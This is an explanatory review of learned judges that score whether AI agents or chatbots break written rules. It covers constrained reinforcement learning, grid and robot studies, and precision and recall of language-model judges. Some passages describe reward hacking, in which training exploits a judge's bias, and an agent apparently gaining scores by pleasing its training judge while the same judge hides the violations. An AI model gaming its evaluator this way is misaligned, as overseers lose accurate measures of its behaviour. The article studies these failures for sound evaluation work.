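# Learned Judges of Written Rules: How Reliable They Are, and the Errors They Share with the Agents They Judge

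## What is a learned judge of rule violations, and when is one needed?

A learned judge of rule violations is a trained model that takes a rule written in ordinary language and a record of what an AI system did, and returns a verdict on whether the system broke the rule. Developers use these judges because many rules, such as "keep a professional tone" or "do not reveal private information", have no exact definition that a program could test. They use the verdicts to help train AI systems and to calculate violation rates, which they use to compare systems and decide whether to release them. A judge's mistakes can therefore affect both what a system learns and what people believe about it.

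### One rule, checked two ways

In a simple case, described in *From Text to Trajectory*, Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2024) placed a software agent on a simulated 12-by-12 grid with some squares of lava, water or grass, and rewarded it for collecting keys, balls and boxes. Each run came with a written rule, such as "Please touch water less than three times." The agent breaks this rule when it steps onto water a third time. A short program can detect this by counting the agent's steps onto water squares and reporting a violation when the count reaches three.

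A model that works from the sentence has no counter unless it has learned something equivalent. If it treats "less than three" and "no more than three" as near-synonyms, it will wrongly allow the third touch. That mistake is easy to imagine because similar rules do allow the number they name. Dong and colleagues also used "Do not cross lava more than five times", which permits the fifth crossing. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2021) collected rules from paid online workers, one of whom wrote "The water should only be stepped on a max of 5 times", which permits the fifth step. A small change of wording moves the limit by one touch, and only runs that reach exactly the number named in the rule show whether a judge has read it correctly.

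In this example, the *rule*, or *constraint*, is the sentence, and the *learned judge* is the model that reads it. The *agent* is the system whose behaviour the judge examines. During training, researchers call the function that picks the agent's actions the *policy*. A *violation label* records the verdict on one rule and one piece of behaviour, usually as 1 for violated and 0 for not violated. The touch counter is a *ground-truth checker*, a program or measurement that determines whether the rule was violated without interpreting language.

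Other names for the judge include "discriminator", "cost predictor" and "critic". *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models* (Lou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls its judge a "cost prediction module". *IF-CRITIC* (2025) uses "critic" for a model that writes an explanation and then decides whether a chatbot's response follows a constraint. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026), the critic is part of a robot safety filter, which interrupts the ordinary controller to prevent a failure described in words. "Critic" also has an older meaning in machine learning, a model that forecasts future reward, whether or not a rule is involved.

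### The constrained decision problem

The grid agent learns by reinforcement learning: it tries actions, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its policy to get more of it. A rule adds a second number, the cost. For a written rule $x$, Yang and colleagues state the problem as

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t C(s_t,a_t,x)\Big]\le h(x).$$

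Here $\pi$ is the policy, $s_t$ the situation at step $t$, $a_t$ the action, $R$ the reward and $C$ the cost. The factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less, and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is an average over the runs that the policy produces. The goal is to collect as much reward as possible on average while keeping the average total cost within a budget $h(x)$.

For the water rule, the cost is 1 at the step where the agent touches water for the third time, and 0 at every other step. Dong and colleagues end the run there, so no run can cost more than 1. Ignoring the discount, the average cost is the share of runs in which the agent breaks the rule, and a budget of 0.05 allows one such run in twenty. Because the third touch looks just like the first, Dong and colleagues let the cost depend on the whole history of the run, not only on the current step.

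Yang and colleagues handle counting rules differently. They count each step onto a forbidden square against a budget equal to the permitted number, which would be two for "less than three times". This budget is not equivalent to the written rule. An agent that touches water four times in half of its runs and never in the other half averages two touches, so it stays within the budget but breaks the rule half the time. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they control violations only on average, and leave stricter requirements to future work.

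A written rule leaves $C$ unspecified. Lou and colleagues write that the cost function is "not known but instead implied" by the sentence. They posit a mapping from every possible sentence to a function that returns 0 or 1, and a learned judge is an attempt to approximate that mapping. Even the word "touch" has to be interpreted. The counter that Yang and colleagues describe goes up when the agent moves forward onto a forbidden square, so an agent that stands on water and turns around adds nothing to the count. Another programmer might count every time step spent on water, which would fit the sentence equally well.

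People can make these decisions by hand, at a price. Dong and colleagues designed more than 200 rules and wrote a checking function for every one, partly so that they could compare agents trained on their judge's verdicts with agents trained on the true ones. For "Do not visit the lava before visiting the water", Yang and colleagues give the formal equivalent:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\mathbf{1}[s_t\in\text{lava}]\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{no earlier visit to water}]=0,$$

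where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A specialist can write that down quickly, but the owner of a household robot probably can't. Lou and colleagues add that the author of a rule such as "avoid anything that could damage you" would have to know every harmful object in the environment in advance. *TraCeS*, a method for learning safety guidance from sparse yes/no labels, starts from the same observation: people often struggle to define unsafe behaviour exactly, yet can say fairly easily whether a particular run was acceptable.

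### Hard and soft constraints

A learned judge saves somebody the work of writing a program to check the water rule, but other rules can't be checked by a program at all. *TinyJudge* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how language models learn to follow instructions, makes the usual distinction between *hard constraints*, which a deterministic program can verify, and *soft constraints*, which need a judgment of meaning. Hard constraints include length limits and "output in JSON format" (a standard layout for structured data). Soft constraints include "maintain a professional tone" and requests for a particular style. In the study's training collection of 22,000 items, soft constraints made up 77.7 per cent. Without a learned judge, a team would have had to discard most of the collection or pay people to label it.

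Checking hard constraints also produces errors. The rule-based checker scored 96.0 per cent against reference labels that three human experts set for a sample of responses. The experts agreed with one another less on soft constraints than on hard ones (0.72 against 0.89 on a standard measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Some of that gap may come from the rating method, since the experts marked hard constraints pass or fail and soft ones on a five-point scale. Still, the "truth" for a soft constraint is a consensus among people, so a judge's measured accuracy depends on whose consensus is used.

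Whether a test for the same concern needs a learned judge can depend on how the evaluator sets it up. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied whether AI agents with long memories leak confidential material. For agents that work inside a computer's file system, they planted unique strings in the credential files and searched the agent's replies, saved files and activity log for them. Any match counts as a violation, so no interpretation is needed. For office assistants that answer emails, a leak can be a paraphrase, or a fact that is harmless to share with one recipient but confidential from another. A string search cannot find these leaks, so the researchers prompted a language model to judge the assistants' behavior.

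A rule-based checker can also provide the labels used to train a learned judge. *Combating Instruction Conflict via Energy-Driven Latent Conflict Detection* (2026) uses a rule-based program to label a response 1 if it breaks any of the developer's constraints (JSON only, forbidden words, length limits) and 0 otherwise. A learned detector is trained on those labels and then used without the program. The program can label many responses with little effort, but its labels cover only what it can test, so the detector isn't directly trained to judge qualities such as tone.

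### Counting a judge's errors

A judge can go wrong in two directions. A *missed violation* is a real violation that the judge passes, like the third touch of water. A *false alarm* is permitted behaviour that the judge marks as a violation, as if it had flagged the second touch. Two ratios keep these apart:

$$\text{recall}=\frac{\text{real violations flagged}}{\text{all real violations}},\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{\text{real violations flagged}}{\text{all flags}}.$$

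Each missed violation lowers recall, and each false alarm lowers precision. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, combines both kinds of error and is badly misleading when violations are rare. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Meta, compares two judges on 1,000 labelled cases, of which 83 were real violations. The last row below adds an imaginary judge that never flags anything.

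| Judge | Violations flagged | Missed violations | False alarms | Correct passes | Recall | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 63 | 20 | 133 | 784 | 0.76 | 0.32 | 0.85 |
| B | 47 | 36 | 69 | 848 | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.90 |
| Never flags | 0 | 83 | 0 | 917 | 0 | undefined | 0.92 |

The useless judge has the highest accuracy. Because 917 of the 1,000 cases broke no rule, accuracy mostly measures how often a judge leaves permitted behaviour alone. For this reason, *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping* (2026), a study of rules against online hate speech, uses precision and recall as its main measures and reports accuracy only as a supplement.

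Precision has a complication of its own, because it depends on how common violations are as well as on the judge. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives the relation. If a share $p$ of cases are real violations, and the judge flags a share $f$ of the permitted cases by mistake, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{p\cdot\text{recall}}{p\cdot\text{recall}+(1-p)\cdot f}.$$

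Judge A flags 133 of 917 permitted cases, so $f$ is about 0.145. If half of all cases were violations, 84 per cent of the same judge's flags would be correct. At the actual violation rate of 8.3 per cent, 32 per cent are correct, and if the rate fell to 1 per cent, only about 5 per cent would be.

*SEQUOR* (2026), a benchmark of constraint following in long conversations, tests candidate judges on pairs of answers, one written to satisfy a constraint and one written to violate it. Half of the test cases are violations, far more than a well-behaved agent would produce, and deliberate violations may be easier to spot than accidental ones. A judge could therefore score well on this test even if most of the violations it flags in ordinary use are false alarms.

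Accuracy and precision also differ in practice. The judge that Dong and colleagues trained for their grid had an accuracy and recall of 0.98 but a precision of only 0.81, so about one flag in five was a false alarm. Together, these figures imply that roughly 8 per cent of the test cases were violations. Al-Tawaha and colleagues compared their judge for office assistants with human annotators on 855 cases and found agreement of about 91 per cent. Like accuracy, agreement does not separate missed violations from false alarms, so it does not show how many of the judge's flags were correct.

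Which of the two judges in the table is better depends on the job. Collot and colleagues prefer Judge A because it has higher *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of violations caught and the share of permitted cases passed (0.81 for A, 0.75 for B). They want to compare how often AI models break rules, and they show that the measured difference between two models is the true difference multiplied by recall minus $f$. A real gap of ten percentage points would appear as about six under Judge A and about five under Judge B. Their argument is convincing for that purpose. But an operator who sends every flag to a human reviewer might reasonably pick B, because Judge A's 16 additional catches come with 64 additional false alarms.

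### Training signal and measurement

Comparing models is an example of *measurement*, which combines the labels into one figure, such as the percentage of runs with a violation. On the cases above, Judge A's labels would give 19.6 per cent, where the true figure is 8.3. The other main use of a judge is as a *training signal*. Each label goes back to the agent as a penalty or a reward, and the agent changes in response. For instance, Zeng and colleagues reward a language model with the sum of two scores, one from code that checks the hard constraints and one from small learned judges of the soft ones.

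Errors do different damage in the two uses. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as

$$\text{score}=\text{true reward}+\text{bias}+\text{noise}.$$

Random noise tends to average out over many examples, but bias does not, because the agent can exploit it, for example by writing longer answers if the judge prefers them. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when training increases the bias term instead of the true reward.

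Using the same judge to train an agent and to check it for violations hides the judge's errors. If the judge wrongly permits a third touch of water, it doesn't penalize that touch in training, so the agent has no reason to stop at two. The same judge then reports no violations, because it shares the agent's error. A second judge or a touch counter might have caught it.

*Autorubric* (2026), a framework for grading AI responses against written criteria, includes a small test of this worry. A Gemini model served as judge both during training and afterwards. It gave perfect scores on 21 of 81 prompts before training and 30 after. A GPT model that had played no part in the training gave 25 before and 26 after. One would expect this difference if much of the gain came from pleasing the first judge, but the evidence is weak. The second judge graded freshly generated responses, so some of the difference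 may be chance variation in what the language model wrote, and the paper says the comparison cannot isolate the cause. Giving both judges the same saved responses would have removed that variation.

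## How does an agent in a simulated world get violation labels from a sentence?

A program can check most rules in a simulated world, but much of the research since 2020 is about how to avoid writing one for every rule. The resulting methods still depend on human knowledge of what counts as a violation, and it isn't always obvious where that knowledge enters.

### Learning from true costs

Prakash, Waytowich and colleagues (2020), in *Guiding Safe Reinforcement Learning Policies Using Structured Language Constraints*, trained a constraint checker by supervised learning. The checker predicted whether a run violated a given rule, with the true cost as the training label. Each predicted violation then became a negative reward for the agent.

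The true labels here came from an existing cost function, so a checker trained on them saves work only if it also handles rules or worlds outside its training set. Yang and colleagues also warn that penalising violations with large negative rewards can destabilise training to the point where the agent stops moving.

Yang and colleagues use two networks. The first reads the rule and the 7-by-7 patch of grid that the agent can see, and marks each square the rule concerns. For the water rule, it should mark every water square. The second reads only the rule and estimates how many visits it permits. Ordinary code then counts the agent's steps onto marked squares. For rules about order, such as no water after grass, the first network also has a memory of past squares, so that water becomes forbidden only after the agent has walked on grass.

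To train these networks, the researchers let an agent wander at random and used the true cost function to work out which squares the marking network should have marked. They trained the other network to minimise the squared error

$$\big(\hat h(x)-h(x)\big)^2,$$

where $h(x)$ is the true limit for rule $x$ and $\hat h(x)$ is the estimate. Squared error treats a confusion of two with three as a small mistake, although it changes the verdict on some runs. The policy also receives the estimate rounded down, so 1.9 arrives as 1.

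After this stage, the researchers stopped using the true costs and trained the policy on predicted ones. Lou and colleagues later described the method as not requiring true costs, which is true of the policy but not of the networks that interpret the rule.

The formal rule also came before the sentence. Each paid worker saw a picture of the grid, a type of block and, for counting rules, a number from 0 to 5, and then wrote an instruction for a friend. The label follows the formal rule even if the worker's wording doesn't match it. A student removed entries that were off topic or unclear, but some odd ones remained. For example, "Do not touch the water or water will become risky" was written for a rule about order, in which the first touch makes later touches dangerous. Most readers would think it forbids the first touch too, and a judge that agreed with them would be marked wrong.

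### Matching a rule to a description

Lou and colleagues wanted to do without true costs altogether. Their judge works on one step of a run at a time:

1. GPT-3.5 condenses the rule to the thing or behaviour it forbids, since people's own wording can be long or vague.
2. An encoder, a small language model related to BERT, turns the condensed rule into a list of numbers called an embedding, $h_c$. Texts with similar meanings should get similar embeddings.
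3. A program examines the agent's observation and action and describes them in words, using fixed sentence templates.
4. The same encoder turns the description into an embedding, $h_o$.
5. The judge reports a violation if the two embeddings are similar enough.

The measure in the last step is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between the embeddings and equals 1 when they point the same way:

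$$\hat c=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \dfrac{h_c\cdot h_o}{\|h_c\|\,\|h_o\|}>T,\\[1ex] 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The threshold $T$ was 0.4 on the grid and 0.55 in a robot navigation task, so the same similarity score can lead to different violation labels in the two environments.

Lou and colleagues also tuned the encoder on pairs of condensed rules, with a target similarity of 1 if both rules forbade the same thing and 0 otherwise. Ten rounds of 128 pairs raised recall from 86.6 to 98.0 per cent, so the tuned judge missed about one violation in fifty. Precision rose from 87.4 to 89.8 per cent, so about one flag in ten was a false alarm. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, rose from 87.0 to 93.7 per cent.

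The condensing step also reduced violations, from 6.8 to 3.2 per run on a map covered in lava except for one winding safe path.

On the same map, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 directly whether each described step broke the rule. GPT-3.5 gave the worst verdicts of all the variants, and the agents trained on them earned the least reward and committed the most violations. GPT-4 missed far fewer violations, and agents learned from its verdicts, but they did worse than agents trained with the similarity method. Both models are now several generations old, so this ranking is probably weak evidence of how well direct prompting works today.

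The paper says that its method needs no true costs at any stage of training, which is correct in the sense that nobody labels individual steps as violations. But the template program in step 3 already has access to what the agent is standing on and describes it in words, so the judge only has to connect a rule about lava with a sentence about lava. Tuning the encoder also required somebody to know which rules forbid the same thing.

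So the hand-written knowledge has moved from the cost functions into the descriptions. This saves work, because one set of templates serves all 20 rules in an environment. It also limits what a judge can enforce, since it can't enforce a minimum distance if the templates never mention distance.

### Matching a rule to a whole run

A description of a single step cannot show whether the agent is touching water for the first or third time. Dong and colleagues therefore built a judge, called TTCT, that compares the rule with everything the agent has done so far. One encoder turns the rule into an embedding $L$. At each step $t$, another encodes the run from its start through that step as an embedding $H_t$.

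Their training data consists of runs paired with rules that those runs break. The researchers collected runs from an agent acting at random, and a program analysed the runs and wrote the matching rules from templates. Each run in a pair ends at the step $T$ where it first breaks its rule. (From here on, $T$ is a step number and no longer a threshold.) One part of the training, the *contrastive loss*, compares all the runs and rules in a batch of $N$ pairs. Let $s_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity between the final embedding of run $i$ and rule $j$, multiplied by a learned scale factor. The model converts these into shares that add up to 1:

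$$p_{ij}=\frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(s_{ik})}.$$

The loss measures how far these shares are from a target that gives more weight to the rules broken by run $i$. A run can break several rules. For example, stepping on water and then lava violates both "Do not touch lava" and "After stepping on water, do not touch lava". The same calculation in the other direction compares each rule with all the runs. Training therefore pulls a rule towards the runs that break it and away from the others.

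The contrastive loss looks only at the end of each run, so the researchers added a *within-trajectory loss* to teach the judge when the violation happened. It converts the similarities between the rule and the successive embeddings $H_1,\dots,H_T$ into shares $p_1,\dots,p_T$, and then minimises

$$-\frac{1}{T}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\log(1-p_t)+\log p_T\Big].$$

Suppose an agent touches water at steps 4, 9 and 15 under the rule "touch water less than three times". The loss pushes the similarity down at steps 4 and 9 and up at step 15. Since the three touches look alike, the encoder can only distinguish the third from the first two by learning to keep count.

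On a test that paired runs with rules, TTCT reached an AUC of 0.98, meaning that a randomly chosen violating pair has a 98% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen non-violating one. A fixed cutoff on these scores gives the recall of 0.98 and precision of 0.81 mentioned earlier, for an F1 score of 0.887. The researchers took the best cutoff from the test curve itself, which probably makes these last three figures slightly too high.

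A larger concern is that the test pairs every run in a batch with every rule in it, so many of the non-violating pairs are easy, such as a run that ended in lava and a rule about grass. Near misses, where the agent stops one touch short of the limit, may be rare. If they made up only 2 per cent of comparisons, a judge that could not count and guessed on them would still have an AUC of about 0.98, provided it ranked 99 per cent of the others correctly.

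The true labels came from the program that wrote the rules. It had to detect what each run had done wrong, so it already contained a working definition of every kind of violation. The training and test rules were a random 80/20 split of one collection, so the test doesn't show how well the judge would read sentences that people wrote freely. There is some evidence that the judge transfers to a new setting. When a judge trained on the grid was used to train agents in a different grid world, with a randomly placed wall of lava, they broke the rules about as rarely as agents trained there on true costs.

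### Can similarity tell "avoid" from "seek", or three from four?

Lou and colleagues count a violation when the description and the rule are about the same thing. This works for "avoid lava", because the agent breaks that rule exactly when the description is about standing on lava. The same description also closely matches "stay on the lava", even though the agent is then obeying the rule, and the comparison can't distinguish the two cases. The benchmark results don't reveal this problem because every rule tested told the agent to avoid something. The condensing step could help if the language model rewrote "stay on the lava" as a ban on leaving it.

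TTCT is better suited to positively phrased rules, because it is trained to match a rule with runs that break it. Some of its rules are already phrased this way, such as "Maintain a safe distance of 0.25 from the hazard". In principle, it could learn to match "stay on the lava" with runs that leave the lava if its training data included such pairs.

Numbers raise a different problem, which a little geometry makes clear. Take two rules, "no more than three" and "no more than four", with embeddings $r_3$ and $r_4$, and a run $o$ with exactly four touches, which breaks only the first. If $\theta(a,b)$ is the angle between two embeddings, then

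$$|\theta(o,r_3)-\theta(o,r_4)|\le\theta(r_3,r_4).$$

Two rules that lie close together must be nearly the same distance from any run. Suppose the encoder gives the two sentences a similarity of 0.99, an angle of about 8 degrees, and the threshold is 0.4. The judge can then be right about both rules only if the run's similarity to the first falls between 0.40 and about 0.53. Cosine similarity allows a correct answer within this narrow range, but the judge will reach it reliably only if the encoder has been trained to place runs precisely or to push the two sentences apart.

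The tuning that Lou and colleagues used would probably pull together any two counting rules that concern the same hazard. TTCT's within-trajectory loss, by contrast, does reward counting. In one example that Dong and colleagues show, the rule allows eight touches of lava, and the model's estimate of danger peaks at the eighth, just before the agent breaks the limit. This is encouraging, but it is a single run chosen for display, and a breakdown of errors by distance from the limit would be much stronger evidence.

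### Why predicted costs worked better than true ones

Dong and colleagues report a result that seems impossible at first: agents trained on TTCT's costs broke fewer rules than agents trained on true costs. They used PPO-Lagrangian, an algorithm that maximises

$$J_R-\alpha J_C,$$

where $J_R$ is the average reward, $J_C$ the average cost, and $\alpha$ a penalty weight that rises whenever the cost goes over budget. On the grid, agents trained on true costs broke the rule in 61 per cent of runs, against 28 per cent with TTCT. They earned almost the same reward (2.71 and 2.70), so the safer agents had not simply given up on the task. Agents that ignored the rules altogether broke them in 88 per cent of runs.

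A judge cannot be more accurate than the true costs, so something else must explain the result. With true costs, an agent that touches water three times receives only one penalty, at the third touch. It has to work out from many such runs that the first two touches brought it closer to the penalty.

TTCT fills the gap with a small cost at every earlier step. One layer predicts a total cost $\hat C$ from the rule alone, another predicts a cost $\hat c_t$ for each step before the violation, and training brings the two into agreement by minimising

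$$\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\hat c_t-\hat C\Big)^2.$$

Neither side of this comparison is measured, so the step costs are guesses about danger rather than violation labels. The guesses seem useful. For example, under a rule where lava takes 3 health points and grass takes 2, the model assigned lava the larger cost.

To find out how much these guesses contribute, the researchers removed them and kept only the judge's verdicts. The table gives the share of runs in which agents broke the rule, for three learning algorithms and two tasks.

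| Task and algorithm | True costs | TTCT's verdicts only | TTCT's verdicts and step costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, PPO-Lagrangian | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| Grid, CPPO-PID | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| Grid, FOCOPS | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Robot, PPO-Lagrangian | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Robot, CPPO-PID | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Robot, FOCOPS | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.10 |

With PPO-Lagrangian on the grid, the verdicts alone gave 0.56, close to the 0.61 for true costs given standard deviations of 0.08 and 0.07. Most of the improvement came from the step costs, which also lowered the violation rate in five of the six comparisons, so denser feedback is the most likely explanation.

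False alarms may have helped too. Lou and colleagues found that their agents were sometimes safer than agents trained on true costs, and suggest that their judge had misclassified risky but permitted actions as violations, which made the agents more cautious. The FOCOPS result on the grid fits this, since the verdicts alone lowered violations but also roughly halved the reward. But if false alarms were the main cause, the verdicts alone should have done better than true costs in all six cases, and they did worse in two. The paper doesn't include an agent trained on true verdicts plus the learned step costs, which would have settled the question.

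These results also show that a judge's accuracy only loosely predicts an agent's behaviour. On the grid, agents with perfect labels broke the rule in most runs under two of the three algorithms, and even the best agents there broke it in more than a quarter of runs. The difficulty of learning from rare penalties affected behaviour more than the judge's mistakes did.

### Rules as code

Several later projects use language models to write the checking program. *Don't Do That!* (Seffo, Djuhera and colleagues, 2025) translates instructions about what a robot should not do into Python functions, to make informal rules easier to give to a planning algorithm. An engineer can read and test such a function, which is hard to do with an embedding.

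Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, apply the idea to agents that must learn from recorded data containing no violations. Their method, PROCO, gives a language model the rule, a written explanation of every number in the agent's observations, and an instruction to err on the side of caution. The model writes a cost function, which the researchers check against up to 100 known unsafe samples and a large set of safe ones. The function should flag all the unsafe samples and 10 to 30 per cent of the safe ones. If it doesn't, the model gets the results and tries again.

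In one task the agent must stay at least 0.3 metres from hazards and not touch pillars. The model's first function flagged hazards within 0.3 metres and pillars within 0.45, which flagged only 2 per cent of the safe samples. The second used 0.6 and 0.75 metres and flagged 40 per cent, so the final function used 0.45 metres for hazards and 0.6 for pillars.

PROCO accepts these false alarms deliberately. It also learns to predict how the world responds to actions, and uses those predictions to simulate what might happen after each recorded moment. Flagging more states as dangerous means that fewer simulated steps separate a state where a violation has become unavoidable from a flagged one, so prediction errors have less room to build up.

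A second task shows why a literal translation of a rule may not be enough. A walking robot must keep its speed below 2.3415, but its observations record only the speed at the end of each step, and the robot can exceed the limit in between. A function with a 5 per cent safety margin caught 98 of the 100 unsafe samples, and a 10 per cent margin caught 99. The model then widened the margin to 15 per cent. Even a perfect score would be modest evidence, because catching 100 out of 100 is compatible with a true miss rate of about 3 per cent, and the model had revised its code in response to the same samples.

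Xue and colleagues tested the full method on 17 simulated tasks. Adding it to an existing algorithm called FISOR cut the average cost from 10.70 to 0.60, where 1 or less counts as safe, and raised the number of tasks with a safe agent from 0 to 15. The agents' caution also lowered the average reward from 0.50 to 0.14. Safety got worse when the researchers left out the call for caution or the checks against data.

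PROCO does not need a hand-written cost function, but a person still has to explain the sensors in detail. For the pillar task, the explanation includes a warning that the radar never shows a distance of zero on contact, because objects have width. Without that warning, a model could easily write a contact test that never triggers.

### Rules matched to images

Camera images could replace descriptions and sensor notes. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* argues for using them because no simple distance formula captures failures such as spilling a liquid or placing a heavy item on a fragile surface. It tests eleven vision-language models, which take both pictures and text, as labellers for a simulated robot arm. Each model receives one image of the scene and one from the robot's wrist, and has to classify whether the robot has disturbed an object that the rule protects.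 The researchers built the underlying collection of 5,000 runs to be rich in failures, and 88.6 per cent contain at least one, so precision measured on it would probably overstate precision in normal use.

*Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) supplements the true costs in driving simulations with image scores. These simulators usually register a cost only when a collision happens, and the researchers wanted to know whether a model could warn of collisions earlier from images of the scene. Their method, VLM-Safe-RL, uses CLIP, a model that scores how well an image fits a text such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier". Scores for desirable descriptions add a bonus to the reward, and scores for undesirable ones feed into the penalty weight of PPO-Lagrangian. The simulator's collision cost still defines what counts as a violation.

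On the hardest driving setting, the share of catastrophic runs (those whose cost was more than four times the budget) fell from 31.6 to 19.4 per cent. The 95 per cent interval for the reduction is 3.2 to 21.8 percentage points. The share rose from 14.0 to 32.7 per cent on the easiest setting and did not clearly change on the middle one. Part of the gain on the hardest setting may come from agents driving less. They had no collision cost but earned very little reward in 28.6 per cent of their runs, compared with 5.2 per cent for ordinary PPO-Lagrangian.

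In a separate racing simulation, Tetteh and Fleming tested whether CLIP's scores gave early warning of a collision by rising in the 1 to 40 steps before it. All 96 AUC values were below 0.5, so the scores tended to be lower before a collision than at other times. They did not run this test on the driving task that improved, so the scores may have given some warning there.

The effect on the penalty weight was also negligible. The method averages the warning scores over thousands of steps before using them, so even a perfect warning signal would have lost its timing. The reward bonus is therefore the main difference between the two kinds of agent, and the experiments do not show why it helped in one setting and hurt in another.

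In *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents*, Chua, Wang and Yao (2025) propose applying learned constraints to agents built from language models. They argue that training on people's preferences often fails to make these agents follow the rules in unfamiliar situations. Much of what these agents do is already text, so a judge can often read it directly, without a template program or a camera.

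## How accurately do language models judge rules about text?

A judge of text must often check several rules at once, because a single request to a chatbot can set a length, a format and a tone. The judge's accuracy depends partly on how the developer divides up the checking.

### From an instruction to a score

In an example from *IF-CRITIC*, a user asks how students can promote traditional culture. The answer must have three points that begin with "First", "Second" and "Third", contain at most 12 words each, and follow logically from one another. Judging the response takes four steps:

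1. A language model splits the instruction into separate rules. Here there are five: answer the question, give three points, open them with the required words, keep each within 12 words, and connect them logically.
2. A program sends the rules and the response to the judge.
3. The judge returns a verdict $j_k$ on each rule $k$, often with a short explanation. In this scheme 1 means that the response follows the rule and 0 that it breaks it, the reverse of the violation labels used so far.
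4. A program combines the $n$ verdicts into a score, usually their average:

$$r=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} j_k.$$

The third point in the example response has 15 words, so a correct judge would fail the response on length, pass it on the other four rules, and give a score of 0.8.

If the first step, splitting instructions into a checklist of rules, misses a rule, the judge never evaluates it. *IF-CRITIC* reports that in 1,000 inspected outputs of its splitting model, 99.3 per cent of the rules and 97.5 per cent of the complete checklists were correct, so splitting probably caused few of its errors. A company policy full of conditions and exceptions may be harder to split than a user's request.

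In the second step, the judge can see the whole response or only part of it. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) studied long documents in which each rule governs one section, such as "write this section in German". It compared judges that saw the whole request and document with judges that saw only the relevant passage and one rule, and concluded that the judge works because of the narrower view. Even with that view, Gemma 4 31B reached an F1 score (averaged over rules kept and rules broken) of only 0.73 on 305 human-labelled cases. The judge gives a mark from 1 to 5, and 4 or more counts as a pass. *LIFT* did not calibrate that cutoff against human labels.

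An average score gives every rule equal weight, which makes little sense if one of them protects private data. The alternative is to require a pass on every rule, but then the judge's errors add up. A judge that gets 92 per cent of verdicts right, with independent errors, will get ten in a row right only 43 per cent of the time.

### Precision against human experts

Zeng and colleagues compared several judges with human experts on 100 cases with hard constraints and 100 with soft ones. The cases came from CFBench, a collection of realistic requests with many kinds of constraint. The table gives each judge's "precision" as a percentage.

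| Judge | Hard, all at once | Hard, one at a time | Soft, all at once | Soft, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.0 | 85.8 | 86.3 | 88.7 |
| QwQ-32B | 80.7 | 83.8 | 78.2 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.5 | 82.6 | 74.5 | 83.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.5 | 74.5 | 71.8 | 75.8 |

The paper gives no formula for precision. It attributes low values to overlooked violations, so precision is most likely the share of passes that are correct, not the share of flags that are correct. On this reading, when Qwen3-32B judged all constraints at once, about a quarter of its passes on soft constraints went to responses that broke the rule. The figure doesn't measure false alarms, and a judge could raise it by passing only the clearest cases.

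The rule-based checker scored 96.0 per cent on hard constraints, about ten points above Gemini 2.5 Pro and almost twenty above Qwen3-32B judging all the rules at once. This is a strong reason to use a program wherever one can check the rule. Gemini scored about the same whether it received the rules together or one at a time, while all three open models did better with one at a time. The samples are small, so a gain of three points could be chance, but Qwen3-32B's gain of nine points on soft constraints is less likely to be.

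### One rule at a time or all at once?

*IF-CRITIC* reports an apparently opposite result. It measures judges by their F1 scores on rules the response violated and on rules it followed. Most reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, had a higher average of these two scores when they judged all the rules together. Other models did better with one rule at a time. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, did better with all the rules together in one study and with one rule at a time in the other, although both studies used requests from CFBench.

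Separating the two kinds of error resolves most of the contradiction. The CFBench test in *IF-CRITIC* has 1,070 verdicts, 252 of them on real violations. If the F1 scores pool all these verdicts, the two scores together determine how many errors of each kind a judge made. The counts below are approximate because the published scores are rounded.

| Judge | Missed, one at a time | Missed, all at once | False alarms, one at a time | False alarms, all at once |
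|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 58 | 91 | 94 | 31 |
| QwQ-32B | 76 | 87 | 86 | 44 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 170 | 181 | 25 | 10 |

All three judges missed more violations when they had to judge all the rules together, which fits what Zeng and colleagues found. They also raised fewer false alarms, enough to increase the F1 score for the two reasoning models. So judging one rule at a time seems to make a judge stricter, but whether it makes the judge better depends on which error matters more. A developer who mainly wants to avoid missed violations should probably use a separate call for each rule.

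### Small judges trained on a larger model's verdicts

Calling a large model separately for each verdict is expensive when training needs millions of them. A common solution is *distillation*, in which a small model learns to reproduce a larger model's verdicts. Zeng and colleagues had Gemini 3.0 Pro label responses, then trained three models of 0.6 billion parameters on those labels, one each for style, structure and semantic content. These models judged a response in 69 milliseconds, compared with 360 for Qwen3-32B.

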